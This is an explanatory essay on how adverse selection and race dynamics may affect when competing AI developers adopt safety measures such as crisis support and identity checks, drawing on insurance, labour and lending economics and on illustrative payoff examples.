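# When competing AI developers adopt costly safety measures, and how adverse selection affects the timing

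## What adverse selection means when developers decide about safety

Adverse selection occurs when costlier or riskier customers tend to choose one seller or contract because the seller cannot see their risk or set prices to match it. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s around used cars and insurance. The same sorting may affect when competing AI developers adopt safety measures, because a measure can change who uses a product as well as how safe it is.

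Suppose a chatbot company is considering crisis support, in which trained staff step in when a user talks about suicide. The managers expect it to help, but they fear that distressed users of rival chatbots will hear about it and switch to theirs. Each such user takes up staff time and brings some chance of a lawsuit if the support fails, yet pays the same subscription as everyone else, or nothing. The companies could avoid this problem by all introducing crisis support at the same time. But a company that goes first has to worry about it, so each has a reason to wait for the others, even if they would all like the support to exist.

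Even a small movement of users could matter. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, talked to it about suicide in a given week. A rival with 10 million weekly users and the same share of distressed ones would have 15,000 of them. If its crisis support drew 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 million, it would gain 12,000 people, which would raise its total number of users by about 0.1% and its crisis caseload by 80%. The 1% is an invented figure, and the true one could be close to zero.

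### Hidden quality and hidden risk

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes markets where buyers know less than sellers about the quality of goods. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a good one and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale.

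In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that quality at three quarters of p, so they will not pay p. No car sells at any price, even though buyers value the cars more than their owners do.

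Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied a market in which the seller is uninformed. Customers know how likely they are to have an accident, but insurers do not, and an insurer must sell a contract to anyone who asks for it. Akerlof had already described this reversed case in a passage on medical insurance, noting that as premiums rise, the people who still apply are increasingly those who feel sure they will need the cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz let insurers change the other terms of a contract as well as its price, and showed that the terms affect who buys it.

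That addition matters for AI because a safety measure is a change to the product. *The IO of Selection Markets* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2021) treats product design as the key difference between the two models. In Akerlof's, products are fixed and only prices change, while in Rothschild and Stiglitz's, companies also compete on product design. The chatbot company's worry therefore fits the insurance model, which is also the starting point for the formal argument about first adopters.

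Adverse selection can persist even when a company can identify its high-risk customers. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998), in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, call selection adverse when people do not pay the extra cost that their choice of plan creates. The law or an employer might require an insurer to charge the standard premium even to applicants it knows are ill. A chatbot company is in much the same position if it can tell from a conversation that a user is in crisis but charges everyone a flat fee.

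Selection can also be advantageous, meaning that a seller's offer draws customers who cost less than average. Einav and colleagues give the example of long-term care insurance, where cautious people want the cover most but tend to need it least. *Selection in Insurance Markets*, by Einav and Finkelstein, reports that researchers have found adverse selection in some insurance markets but not others, and advantageous selection in some. A safer chatbot would therefore not necessarily attract users who are costly to serve. Staffed crisis support might appeal to people in distress, but it might just as easily appeal to parents, schools and careful employers, who would rarely need it. Which group would dominate is an empirical question that the evidence from insurance does not settle for AI.

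### What developers and users cannot see

Both kinds of ignorance exist in AI, and they are easy to run together.

Developers do not fully know which users are risky, meaning that their use is more likely than average to end in harm, whether through bad intent or vulnerability. Developers can learn little about this from a new account. What users type later gives clues, but these can mislead. OpenAI, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), acknowledges that even an alert reviewed by trained staff may not always reflect what the person is going through. Malicious users are harder still to identify because they have a motive to look ordinary.

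Users do not know how safe a model is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane. People who cannot judge a system's risk cannot pay more for a safer one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but keep much of this information private. This is Akerlof's problem, which weakens the reward for being safe and would do so even if all users were equally risky.

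The distinction matters in practice because the obvious remedy for users' ignorance may worsen the developers' problem. If outside auditors published reliable ratings of crisis support, buyers could reward the best provider, but distressed users could also find it more easily. Cutler and Zeckhauser report a similar case from health insurance. In 1994 the Massachusetts agency that buys cover for state and local employees looked informally at the mental health services of ten managed-care plans. All ten told members that they offered the minimum that the state required. Eight in fact gave more generous benefits in critical cases, but didn't tell members because they did not want to attract people who would use those benefits. The evidence is weak, since Cutler and Zeckhauser knew of the study only through a personal communication and it was informal. Still, the case closely parallels that of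 the chatbot company, and it shows that a provider can offer better care without publicizing it instead of waiting. No comparable evidence has turned up for AI developers.

### Which safety measures would sort users

Whether adverse selection gives a developer a reason to delay a safety measure depends on the measure. The expectations below follow from the definitions and from insurers' experience. They are not findings about AI users.

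A protective measure serves risky users better and so may attract them. One example is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026. It lets an adult user name another adult, who must accept the role. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, a small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and may send the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. Another example is the local crisis helplines that OpenAI added to ChatGPT with a partner, ThroughLine. The developer that adopts such measures first can expect adverse selection, but the burden depends on the measure. Under Trusted Contact, more distressed users mean more reviews for OpenAI's own staff, whereas outside professionals and volunteers answer the helplines. The direction of selection is also uncertain, because someone who dreads having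 a relative alerted can decline to enrol or may prefer a chatbot without the feature.

An exclusionary measure refuses, checks or removes risky users, and so may send them to rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe two that AI companies already use: know-your-customer screening, which verifies customers' identities before granting access, and disabling the accounts of users found engaging in crime. The first adopter should expect advantageous selection, because it keeps ordinary customers while some of the risky ones go elsewhere. This effect alone would give a developer reason to adopt early and its rivals reason to follow quickly. However, screening also puts off honest customers who dislike handing over identity documents, and some of the harm may only move to another developer's product.

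That reasoning assumes that risky users are costly to the developer, which is often untrue. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. When someone uses a model to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim bears the distress, and Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may therefore have too little incentive to prevent such harm. To the developer, a malicious user who never causes it a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal is just a paying customer, so a rival that inherits such users from a stricter competitor may not mind. Distressed users who need staff time are a clearer case of adverse selection as it occurs in insurance, because the developer pays directly for looking after them.

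An internal measure is one that users do not notice. The main example is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Another is protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, against theft. Such measures take time and money but do not directly sort users. Spending six more weeks on tests does not in itself attract people in crisis or deter fraudsters. Testing can, however, lead to a measure that does sort users. If tests reveal that a model can help with cyberattacks and the developer then restricts that use, some users may leave because of the restriction.

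Much of the public argument about AI safety and competition concerns testing. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It may lose customers of every kind. That would be a serious commercial harm, but it would not be adverse selection, which concerns the mix of customers a developer ends up with.

### Reasons to wait that have nothing to do with selection

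A developer may put off a safety measure for several reasons that would apply even if all its users were alike.

The most obvious drawback of safety measures for a developer is expense. Askell and colleagues list data collection, testing, research into social effects and technical work on reliability, and they warn that a company may never recover these costs through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. They also give examples of measures that make a product worse, such as a speed limit on self-driving cars, or rule out a profitable one, such as a decision not to build a certain kind of facial recognition system.

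Safety work also takes time, which can delay a release. A developer that releases before its rivals may gain a lasting benefit, called a first-mover advantage, because users find it troublesome to switch and the leader can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Each month spent on safety puts that advantage at risk. Its size is uncertain, however. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and cite arguments that the benefits of arriving late are often greater. If that holds for AI, developers lose less by delaying a release to work on safety. The results of AI race models depend largely on the size of the first-mover advantage.

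Developers may also wait so that they can learn from a rival's experience. A late entrant can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and find out what regulators will demand. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms and show that each may hold back its product to learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. Their model covers the release of AI systems, so applying it to safety measures is an inference, though an easy one. A company unsure whether crisis staff can judge a conversation in time, or whether offering them creates new legal duties, can let a competitor find out, and it would have this reason to wait even if no distressed users switched chatbots.

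Developers may also delay because buyers give little reward for safety they cannot see and because harm falls on outsiders. Since delay has so many possible explanations, it is poor evidence of adverse selection on its own. Selection would be a more likely explanation if developers held back on protective measures while readily adopting exclusionary ones, or if a first adopter's share of costly users rose after a launch while its rivals' share fell. Slow progress on internal measures is not evidence for or against selection.

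No study found so far tests whether an AI developer that adopts a safety measure first attracts riskier users, and whether its rivals hold back for that reason. Recent work on AI competition is mostly about racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, compares how often the winners and losers of a laboratory race chose unsafe development. This helps show how losing time affects developers, but not which users each developer attracts. The case for adverse selection in AI therefore has to rest on indirect evidence: economic theory, models of races, laboratory experiments on racing and on hidden quality, and the record of health insurance, employment and lending, where researchers have been able to follow customers or workers and their costs. The evidence from AI itself consists of developers' published policies, the dates on which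 they adopted particular measures, and scattered reports of where users go when one service turns them away.

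## Economic theory: why the first adopter can get the riskiest users

The economic model closest to the chatbot company's problem is about dismissing workers. Employers can keep the right to dismiss workers "at will", for any reason or none, or they can promise to dismiss them only for "just cause", a reason they could prove to an outsider such as a court. Levine (1991), in *Just-Cause Employment Policies in the Presence of Worker Adverse Selection*, argues that a firm may refuse to make this promise on its own, even if there would be a net gain from every firm making it, because the first firm to do so attracts the workers every firm would rather avoid.

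### How a good policy draws the wrong workers

The puzzle arises only because the promise is valuable. Balan and Hanner (2010), in *Job Insecurity isn't Always Efficient*, explain why it is valuable in Levine's model. At-will firms get people to work hard by paying them more than the job would otherwise require, so that they fear losing it. At those wages firms hire fewer people, and some who want work cannot find it. It would be cheaper to use a bond, a sum that a worker deposits on joining and forfeits if the firm dismisses him for shirking. But a sensible worker would not deposit money with an employer who can dismiss him on a whim and keep it. A just-cause firm has given up that power, so workers will trust it with a bond, and it can rely less on high wages and employ more people.

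Some workers give little effort in ways an employer can see but cannot prove. An at-will firm can fire these workers or frighten them into working, but a firm that has promised to fire only for just cause has to keep them. If every firm makes this promise, each employs its share of shirkers, and the gains may outweigh the burden. If only one firm makes it, shirkers everywhere have a reason to seek jobs there, and the firm ends up with far more than its share. For some parameter values in the model, a lone just-cause firm cannot survive, even though employment would be higher if all firms were like it. Levine concludes that a law requiring just cause could raise efficiency.

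Good workers like job security too. If they also applied to the lone firm, it could hire at random from the queue and get the same mix of people as other firms. To rule this out, Levine assumes that working for the lone firm carries a "mobility cost" that shirkers are more willing than others to bear. His result depends on that assumption. Balan and Hanner show in their own model that if there is no such cost and all workers value security equally, the market already does as well as it would under a ban on at-will employment.

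Crisis support on a chatbot has costs similar to those of the just-cause promise, though a person in distress is not shirking. It is valuable, but some users will need it far more than others, and a company that offers it alone may attract too many of these heavy users. Here the mobility cost is the trouble of opening a new account, losing old conversations, and getting used to a new product. Levine's argument applies only if risky users are more willing to switch than ordinary ones. They might be, since they have more to gain, but people in a crisis might also be the least likely to shop around.

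### Too few secure jobs, or too many

Balan and Hanner show that, even for jobs, adverse selection does not always result in too little of the good policy.

Their model leaves out bonds, high wages to motivate effort, and mobility costs. Workers differ in how much they dislike insecurity, and just-cause firms pay all their workers the same wage, which equals average output per worker. Careers last two periods. A shirker in a just-cause firm produces nothing and avoids effort, which is worth *e* to him per period. He therefore gains 2*e* more from the job than a hard worker who dislikes insecurity equally, so the minimum dislike of insecurity at which he will take the job is 2*e* lower. This difference alone gives just-cause firms more than their share of shirkers.

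The equal wage then distorts everyone's choice. A hard worker who joins a just-cause firm raises average output and therefore his colleagues' pay, but he ignores this benefit when he decides, so hard workers are too reluctant to join. A shirker lowers his colleagues' pay and ignores that as well, so shirkers are too eager to join. Because these errors have opposite effects on the total number of just-cause jobs, that number can be too low or too high.

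Balan and Hanner give numerical examples in which 5% of workers are shirkers. If skills have a 98% chance of staying useful in the second half of a career, banning at-will employment raises total welfare, but a moderate tax on it raises welfare more. If the chance is 94%, the ban lowers welfare, because just-cause firms must keep more people whose skills are out of date. With a different spread of attitudes to risk, any tax lowers welfare, because a growing proportion of the workers it moves into secure jobs are shirkers.

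A protective measure for AI might therefore spread slowly because of adverse selection and still not be worth requiring of everyone. Deciding whether to require it would involve comparing its benefits with its full cost. The flat subscription fee is a close counterpart to the equal wage. Balan and Hanner point out that the distortion would disappear if firms paid each worker according to what he produced.

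### A protective measure: each developer waits

The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate how Levine's reasoning might work for two AI developers. The figures don't estimate how large the effect is in practice.

Each developer has 1,000 users, 950 ordinary and 50 risky. All amounts are annual. The safety measure, say staffed crisis support, has a fixed cost of $1,000. It makes each ordinary user worth $4 more, perhaps because parents and employers will pay extra for a product that has it. It also raises the cost of each risky user, net of anything that user pays, from $25 to $65, because staff now step in.

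If both developers adopt, no user has a reason to switch. Each developer gains $3,800 from its ordinary users, pays the $1,000, and spends an extra $2,000 on its 50 risky users ($40 each), leaving a gain of $800.

Now suppose that one developer adopts alone and 40 of its rival's risky users switch to it. It now serves 90 risky users at $65 each, for a total of $5,850, up from $1,250. Even with the $3,800 from ordinary users, it ends the year $1,800 worse off. Its rival, which did not adopt, saves $1,000 because it has lost 40 users who cost it $25 each.

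So neither developer adopts. A developer that expects its rival to hold back avoids an $1,800 loss by holding back too. One that expects its rival to adopt gets $1,000 by holding back, instead of $800 by adopting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to adopt together would need enforcement, because each developer would earn more by breaking it.

The problem is much milder if a risky user costs an adopter $40 but costs a non-adopter nothing. This could happen because a company without crisis support may not notice that a user is in distress, and so may spend nothing on him. Joint adoption still gains each developer $800. A lone adopter with 90 risky users pays $3,600 for them and loses $800 overall, while its rival gains nothing, since the users who left had cost it nothing. A developer that expects its rival to adopt will therefore adopt as well, because $800 is better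 than zero. "All adopt" and "none adopts" are both stable, and the developers need only a reason to expect each other to adopt, such as a shared launch date. If fewer than 20 risky users move to the first adopter, going first is profitable even without that expectation.

The number of risky users who move matters just as much under the original costs. A lone adopter gains $800 minus $65 for each risky user who arrives, and its rival gains $25 for each one who leaves. If 12 or fewer move, going first pays. If between 13 and 31 move, neither developer will go first, but each would match the other. If more than 32 move, a developer prefers to stay out even after its rival has adopted. Whether two developers face a true dilemma or just a failure of coordination therefore depends on how many risky users would switch, and nobody has measured this for AI.

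Timing also matters because users who have switched once may stay where they are. Suppose that, under the original costs, the rival adopts some months later and the 40 risky users who switched do not go back. The rival now has only 10 risky users, who cost it $650 in a full year, compared with $1,250 for the 50 it had before. After adding the $3,800 from ordinary users and subtracting the fixed cost, it is $3,400 ahead, while the first adopter is still $1,800 behind. The rival therefore wants to offer crisis support, but only after the other developer does. If both developers reason this way, they are in a war of attrition, in which each side waits at a cost for the other to give in.

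### An exclusionary measure: the rival follows

Risky users move away from the first adopter when the safety measure keeps them out. Suppose a developer introduces identity checks that cost $1.50 for each of its 950 ordinary users and remove all 50 risky users, who had cost it $25 each. It spends $1,425 and saves $1,250, so it loses $175. The developer would not go first to save money, but the loss is small enough that it might do so after a scandal or because a manager is uneasy.

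If all 50 risky users go to the rival, it has 100 and is $1,250 worse off than before. It can remove all 100 by introducing the same checks. The checks cost $1,425, but the rival also saves the $1,250 that its original 50 risky users had cost, which cuts its loss to $175, so it follows. The incentive to follow is much stronger than the incentive to lead because the follower has twice as many risky users to remove. Going first saves money only if the checks cost less than about $1.32 per ordinary user, whereas following is worthwhile at anything up to about $2.63.

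If the harm that risky users do falls entirely on outsiders, however, the 50 newcomers cost the rival nothing. Checks would cost it $1,425 and save nothing, so it does not adopt them. The first adopter also loses $1,425, and the same 100 risky users carry on as before, half of them with a different chatbot. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes.

Risky users may even be profitable. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models based on game theory, includes a fictional negotiation between two AI companies over safeguards against abuse. If one is strict and the other lax, most of the high-paying borderline and malicious users go to the lax one. Each company does best as the only lax one and worst as the only strict one, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. The scenario isn't evidence of what users actually do, but it shows how an exclusionary measure can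 stall for the same reason as a protective one.

The table compares the four versions of the example. Each figure is a developer's yearly gain or loss compared with neither adopting.

| Measure | Who pays for risky users | Both adopt (each) | Lone adopter | Its rival | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | Adopter $65, non-adopter $25 | +$800 | −$1,800 | +$1,000 | None adopts |
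| Protective | Adopter $40, non-adopter $0 | +$800 | −$800 | $0 | All adopt, or none |
| Exclusionary | Developer, $25 each | −$175 | −$175 | −$1,250 | All adopt, or none |
| Exclusionary | Outsiders | −$1,425 | −$1,425 | $0 | None adopts |

The first developer to adopt a protective measure is at a disadvantage because risky users move to it. An exclusionary measure instead sends them to the developer that lags, which is worse off if those users cost it money. Adopting an exclusionary measure can also leave both developers worse off. If both introduce identity checks at $1.50 per user, each is $175 worse off than if neither had, but a developer that stopped alone would take on all the users the other refuses.

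### Borrowers whom one bank has turned down

Economists have studied this most closely in lending, where an applicant rejected by one bank can try another. In *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990), each bank runs its own imperfect test of whether an applicant will repay. With more banks, more applicants pass at least one test, some by luck, so the average quality of borrowers falls. Broecker also finds that when all banks charge the same interest rate, any one of them can attract better borrowers by charging slightly less. This is because applicants who pass several tests choose the lowest rate, which leaves the other banks with applicants whom the lowest-rate bank rejected.

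Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, calculates how fast the quality of borrowers declines as the number of banks grows. Suppose every bank's test is right 90% of the time and rejected applicants keep trying until they have asked every bank. By Shaffer's formulas, a bad borrower has a 10% chance of getting a loan in a town with one bank and an 88% chance in a town with 20. If four in five applicants are good, bad borrowers make up under 3% of those who get loans in the town with one bank and 18% in the town with 20. If bad borrowers repay half of what they owe and the interest rate is 10%, lenders' combined profit falls from about 6.3 cents per dollar sought to about a tenth of a cent.

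The same arithmetic would apply if AI developers each ran their own checks on users. If twenty developers each stopped 90% of malicious users, 88% of those who tried all twenty would get past at least one developer's checks. This is a worst case because it assumes that the checks' errors are independent and that no one gives up. Shaffer expects rejected borrowers to stop applying eventually, because each application takes time and repeated refusals are discouraging.

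He adds that a new bank is especially exposed because it faces a backlog of applicants whom established banks have rejected over the years. An AI developer that enters the market after its competitors have tightened their checks could face a similar backlog.

One remedy is for lenders to use the same test, such as a shared credit score, so that an applicant who fails at one bank fails at all of them. In Shaffer's 20-bank example, a shared test that is right only 53% of the time produces the same rate of losses as 20 independent tests that are each right 90% of the time. But the shared test also turns away 47% of the good borrowers, who then can't borrow from any of the banks. When bad borrowers are fewer and repay more of their debts, a shared test has to be almost 90% accurate before lenders earn as much from it as from their own tests.

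For AI developers, a shared test might be a common identity check or a joint list of banned accounts. The closest equivalent in lending is a credit register that shows when another lender has rejected an applicant. Eccles and Siciliani (2022) point out in *Should lenders be able to observe who recently accessed a credit report?* that an earlier application elsewhere can be informative in itself. A joint list would give developers the same kind of information, but the whole industry could then repeat one company's mistake.

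*A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) models how screening by banks changes the pool of borrowers over time. Banks choose whether to screen applicants by paying for information that exposes some of the bad borrowers. When one bank screens, the people it rejects return to the pool of applicants, which gives other banks more reason to screen later. The market can settle into a lasting state where no bank screens and the pool stays good enough that none needs to, or one where every bank screens and the pool stays bad. A temporary shock can move the market permanently from the good state to the bad one.

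In this lending model, everyone is better off when no lender screens. That conclusion should not carry over to AI. A bad borrower wastes money, but someone who uses an AI model to plan an attack may injure people outside the market, and the lending model does not include the benefit of keeping that person out. As in lending, though, one AI company's refusals can put pressure on the next.

Stricter screening by one firm gives others a reason to follow only if the people it rejects try elsewhere. Fishman and colleagues cite a model by Farboodi and Kondor in which rejected borrowers go bankrupt and leave the market, so tighter standards at one time reduce the need for them later and banks have less reason to follow. Similarly, if an AI developer bans fraudsters and they quickly sign up elsewhere, its rivals will soon have to decide what to do about them, but if most lose interest in AI, its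 rivals will barely notice.

### If ordinary users also prefer the safer product

The crisis support example assumes that only risky users switch. This may well be false, and surprisingly few ordinary users would have to switch to overturn the result.

Suppose an ordinary user is worth $20 a year to a developer without crisis support and $24 to one with it. A lone adopter that attracts 40 of its rival's risky users (80%) loses $1,800, but it breaks even if 75 of the rival's ordinary users (8%) switch too. The rival's $1,000 gain from losing risky users shrinks by $20 for each ordinary user who leaves, so the rival does better to adopt once 11 have left. Risky users are still far more likely to switch, so adverse selection remains, but it no longer decides the outcome.

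Adverse selection therefore depends on which users are close to switching. Veiga and Weyl (2013) derive a general rule for insurance in *Product Design in Selection Markets*. An insurer's incentive to change a feature to attract cheaper customers depends on its marginal customers, those on the point of joining or leaving. The incentive is proportional to the covariance, among these customers, between what they would pay for the feature and what they cost to serve. The covariance is high when those who value the feature most are also the most expensive. A company can have thousands of costly users and no selection problem if none of them is considering a switch.

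Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, argue that a single powerful seller sets its product's safety to suit the marginal customer, the one who is undecided about buying. For example, someone who uses a table saw every day gets more out of it than an occasional user but also has more accidents. The marginal customer is the occasional user, who cares little about a better guard, so the seller makes the saw too dangerous. If the people most prone to accidents instead gain least from the product, the marginal customer values safety highly, and the seller makes the product safer than is worthwhile.

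If distressed users are the ones most attached to their chatbot, they will not move to a rival for better crisis support. The first adopter would then not have to worry about attracting many of them, but their current provider would also have less reason to offer the support, since it would not lose them by failing to do so. Protection could therefore spread slowly even without adverse selection.

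Work on social media suggests that exclusionary measures can also drive ordinary users away or attract them. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) describes how a new platform may accept people banned from the dominant one, and perhaps draw other users after them, or may set stricter rules to attract users who dislike what they read there. Sasaki and Langbort (2024), in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, derive conditions under which a popular platform can enforce strict rules without losing users, which depend partly on the size and cohesion of its communities. Chatbot users mostly talk to the software rather than to one another, so a banned user is less likely to take friends along. Exclusion should therefore be less commercially risky for an AI developer than for a social network, though this is an untested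 inference.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which safety helps firms attract ordinary customers. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost these firms money, and each firm can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. A firm with lower costs takes business from its competitors, so competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. The supplier may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of the safety it adds.

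This is close to the opposite of Levine's conclusion, and much of the difference comes from the assumptions about customers. Tsoy uses representative consumers, each of whom stands for the average of all consumers, so there is no group of unusually risky customers who could leave one firm for another. Accident costs rise in proportion to how much the firms use the model. Tsoy's analysis also covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophic risks. It is a reasonable account of how competition could encourage safety if users were alike, but it can't show what happens when they are not.

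### If prices adjust

The example also holds prices fixed apart from the $4 that ordinary users are worth. A lone adopter with 950 ordinary users and 90 risky ones could try to recover its $1,800 loss by charging all 1,040 users another $1.73 each. But if $4 is already the most that ordinary users will pay for crisis support, some will leave for the cheaper rival. The cost of the same 90 risky users then falls on fewer people, so the price has to rise again and more ordinary users leave.

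Charging separately for the extra protection may not work either. Cutler and Zeckhauser give an example with two health plans. A high-risk person costs $70 to cover under a moderate plan and $100 under a generous one. High-risk people value the extra cover at $40, more than the additional $30 it costs, so they ought to have the generous plan. Low-risk people cost $40 and $60 to cover and value the extra cover at only $15, so they belong in the moderate plan. If everyone chooses accordingly, the premiums that cover costs are $40 for the moderate plan and $100 for the generous one. But high-risk people must then pay $60 more for extra cover they value at $40, so they switch to the moderate plan and the generous plan closes. Half of the $60 difference arises because the moderate plan has healthier members.

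A paid tier with crisis support could fail in the same way. Its price would have to cover the cost of serving the people who choose it, and some people who would benefit would stay on the ordinary tier. A developer could avoid this by charging according to individual risk, if it could measure that risk, but few companies would want to justify charging suicidal customers more.

Flexible prices can even create the problem. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2010) models firms that make a dangerous product and compete on price and on how much they promise to pay an injured customer. Buyers can't see how carefully a firm makes the product, so the promised payment gives the firm its reason to be careful. If every firm promised full compensation, customers would shop on price alone, and careful customers would subsidize accident-prone ones. A firm can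 then win over the careful customers by cutting the price and the promised payment together. These customers accept the deal knowing that a firm that pays less for accidents will take fewer precautions. Competition leaves both the payments and the product's safety too low.

Choi and Spier's remedy is to make firms liable for injuries and bar customers from waiving that liability. In the crisis-support example, a non-adopter pays only $25 for each risky user. Suppose court-imposed liability raised that figure while an adopter's cost stayed at $65. Above $45, a developer would adopt if its rival did. Above $61, it would adopt whatever its rival did, even if adopting attracted 40 more risky users, because leaving its existing 50 without support would cost nearly as much as supporting them.

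## Models of the timing of safety decisions in AI races

Economic models of AI races usually leave out users. Firms in these models hurry because they benefit from being first, and hold back because moving early is risky or because they can learn from a rival's experience by waiting. In an early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), developers choose only once how much safety to give up for speed. Several models from 2026 let firms wait, watch each other and respond.

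The pressures described in these models could delay a safety measure, either together with adverse selection or in its place. The models are all theoretical. They predict what profit-seeking firms would do under stated assumptions, and are not evidence of what AI developers have done.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

The model by Choi and colleagues has two periods and two firms, each of which has built an AI product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. If the firm releases the product in the first period, everyone learns by the end of that period whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. The precision of the test is the probability that an unsafe product fails it. A safe product never fails, so a failure proves that the product is unsafe, while a pass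 only makes it more likely that the product is safe.

Two further assumptions make each firm care about what the other does. First, the risks are correlated. Many AI systems are built on the same few underlying models, so if one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. Second, a firm that released a safe product in the first period has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives in the second.

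Choi and colleagues concentrate on products so risky that an early release loses money on average in the first period. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. A firm alone in the market earns $100 million a period from a safe product and pays $100 million in damages for an unsafe one. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. If both firms are in the market, they share the profits or damages.

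| Assumptions | Both wait (each) | Both release (each) | Lone releaser | Its rival | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk, perfect test, first mover keeps 80% | $22.5m | $17.5m | $26.0m | $9.0m | Both release |
| Independent risks, perfect test, first mover keeps 80% | $34.9m | $29.9m | $31.0m | $28.8m | Both release, or both wait |
| Same risk, test catches 87%, first mover keeps 55% | $15.8m | $17.5m | $14.8m | $20.3m | Both wait |

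In the first row, a perfect test reveals everything that a release would, so the firms do best if both wait. But each earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. A head start brings an extra 30% of the market in the 45% of cases where both products are safe, which is worth $13.5 million on average. An early release loses only $10 million on average. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom.

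The second row shows the effect of correlation between the risks. If the risks are independent, both products are safe only 20% of the time. A firm with a safe product will often have no competitor in the second period, so a head start is worth only about $6 million and neither firm wants to go first. But each would match an early release by the other, because sharing the market halves the early loss. The firms can therefore both release prematurely out of fear of missing out, even though both would prefer to wait.

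In the third row the problem is reversed. Neither firm releases early, so neither learns what a release would show. The head start is small and the test misses 13% of unsafe products, while a rival's release would reveal for certain whether the product is safe. The firms would earn more in total if at least one of them released early, but each would rather wait and learn from the other's release.

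Correlation between the products' risks can therefore strengthen the incentive to rush or the incentive to wait. It makes a head start more valuable, because both products are more likely to be safe and compete in the market, and it makes a rival's release more informative. Choi and colleagues find that when the risks are identical, firms rush if tests are precise and wait for the other firm if tests are imprecise. A better test makes waiting the best joint policy, but a large head start may still tempt each firm to release. They also find that, learning aside, a firm has reason to wait if the head start is small and its rival's product is likely to fail, because it may soon have the market to itself.

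Liability, the remedy discussed at the end of the previous section, is not enough in this model. Choi and colleagues show how to set damages so that the firms' joint interest matches society's, but each firm may still release early to gain a head start. They suggest reducing first-mover advantages, for example through public support for open models, and encouraging more variety in how firms build their systems. If these measures fail, they see a case for regulating releases directly.

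In the model, a firm that waits keeps a possibly dangerous product off the market, whereas a developer that waits to see how a rival's crisis support turns out leaves its own users without such support. If the model's reasoning also applies to safety measures, delays should be longest where chatbots are similar, developers learn little from small pilots, and the first adopter gains few customers. Developers could have no reason to wait if they could learn most of what a full launch would teach them from a pilot.

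### Stopping before a rival does

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a more drastic decision, when to stop developing a dangerous technology. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is irreversible. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears only when both firms have stopped. A firm that stops alone therefore gives up the gains from further progress, loses profits as its rival advances, and still faces the risk of disaster.

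If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past the point where it would stop if it assumed its rival would never advance another step. That assumption is too optimistic, so a firm that held it would continue for longer than it otherwise would. It would stop once further progress raised its profits at a slower percentage rate than the rate at which disaster threatens. If one firm stopped there, the other would see that its rival was standing still and would stop too. Each firm therefore stops by this point, because doing so ends the danger.

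Competition still matters a lot below that limit. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technological progress when the two firms always split the market equally. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.3 after about one unit, where the firms stop. If the firm with the better technology wins a larger share, the growth rate for two evenly matched firms rises to 0.8, and the limit moves to about 3.5 units.

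The limit no longer holds if news of a stop arrives late. Until the rival hears that a firm has stopped, it keeps advancing, takes business from that firm and prolongs the danger. Each firm therefore prefers to stop second, after learning that the other has stopped. This is a war of attrition, like the one in the crisis-support example, but the first firm to act is hurt by falling behind its rival rather than by attracting risky users who stay.

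When news that one firm has stopped reaches its rival slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. When the news travels fast enough, they always stop eventually, and on average they overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with illustrative numbers, not estimates for AI. With time measured in years, stopping together is worth ten years of current profit, racing forever is worth about 1.2 years, and stopping alone with no response is worth about 0.7. Stopping first then beats racing forever as long as the news takes less than 15 years on average to arrive. The threshold is so high because a joint stop is worth far more than a race, so even a small chance that the rival hears in time justifies stopping.

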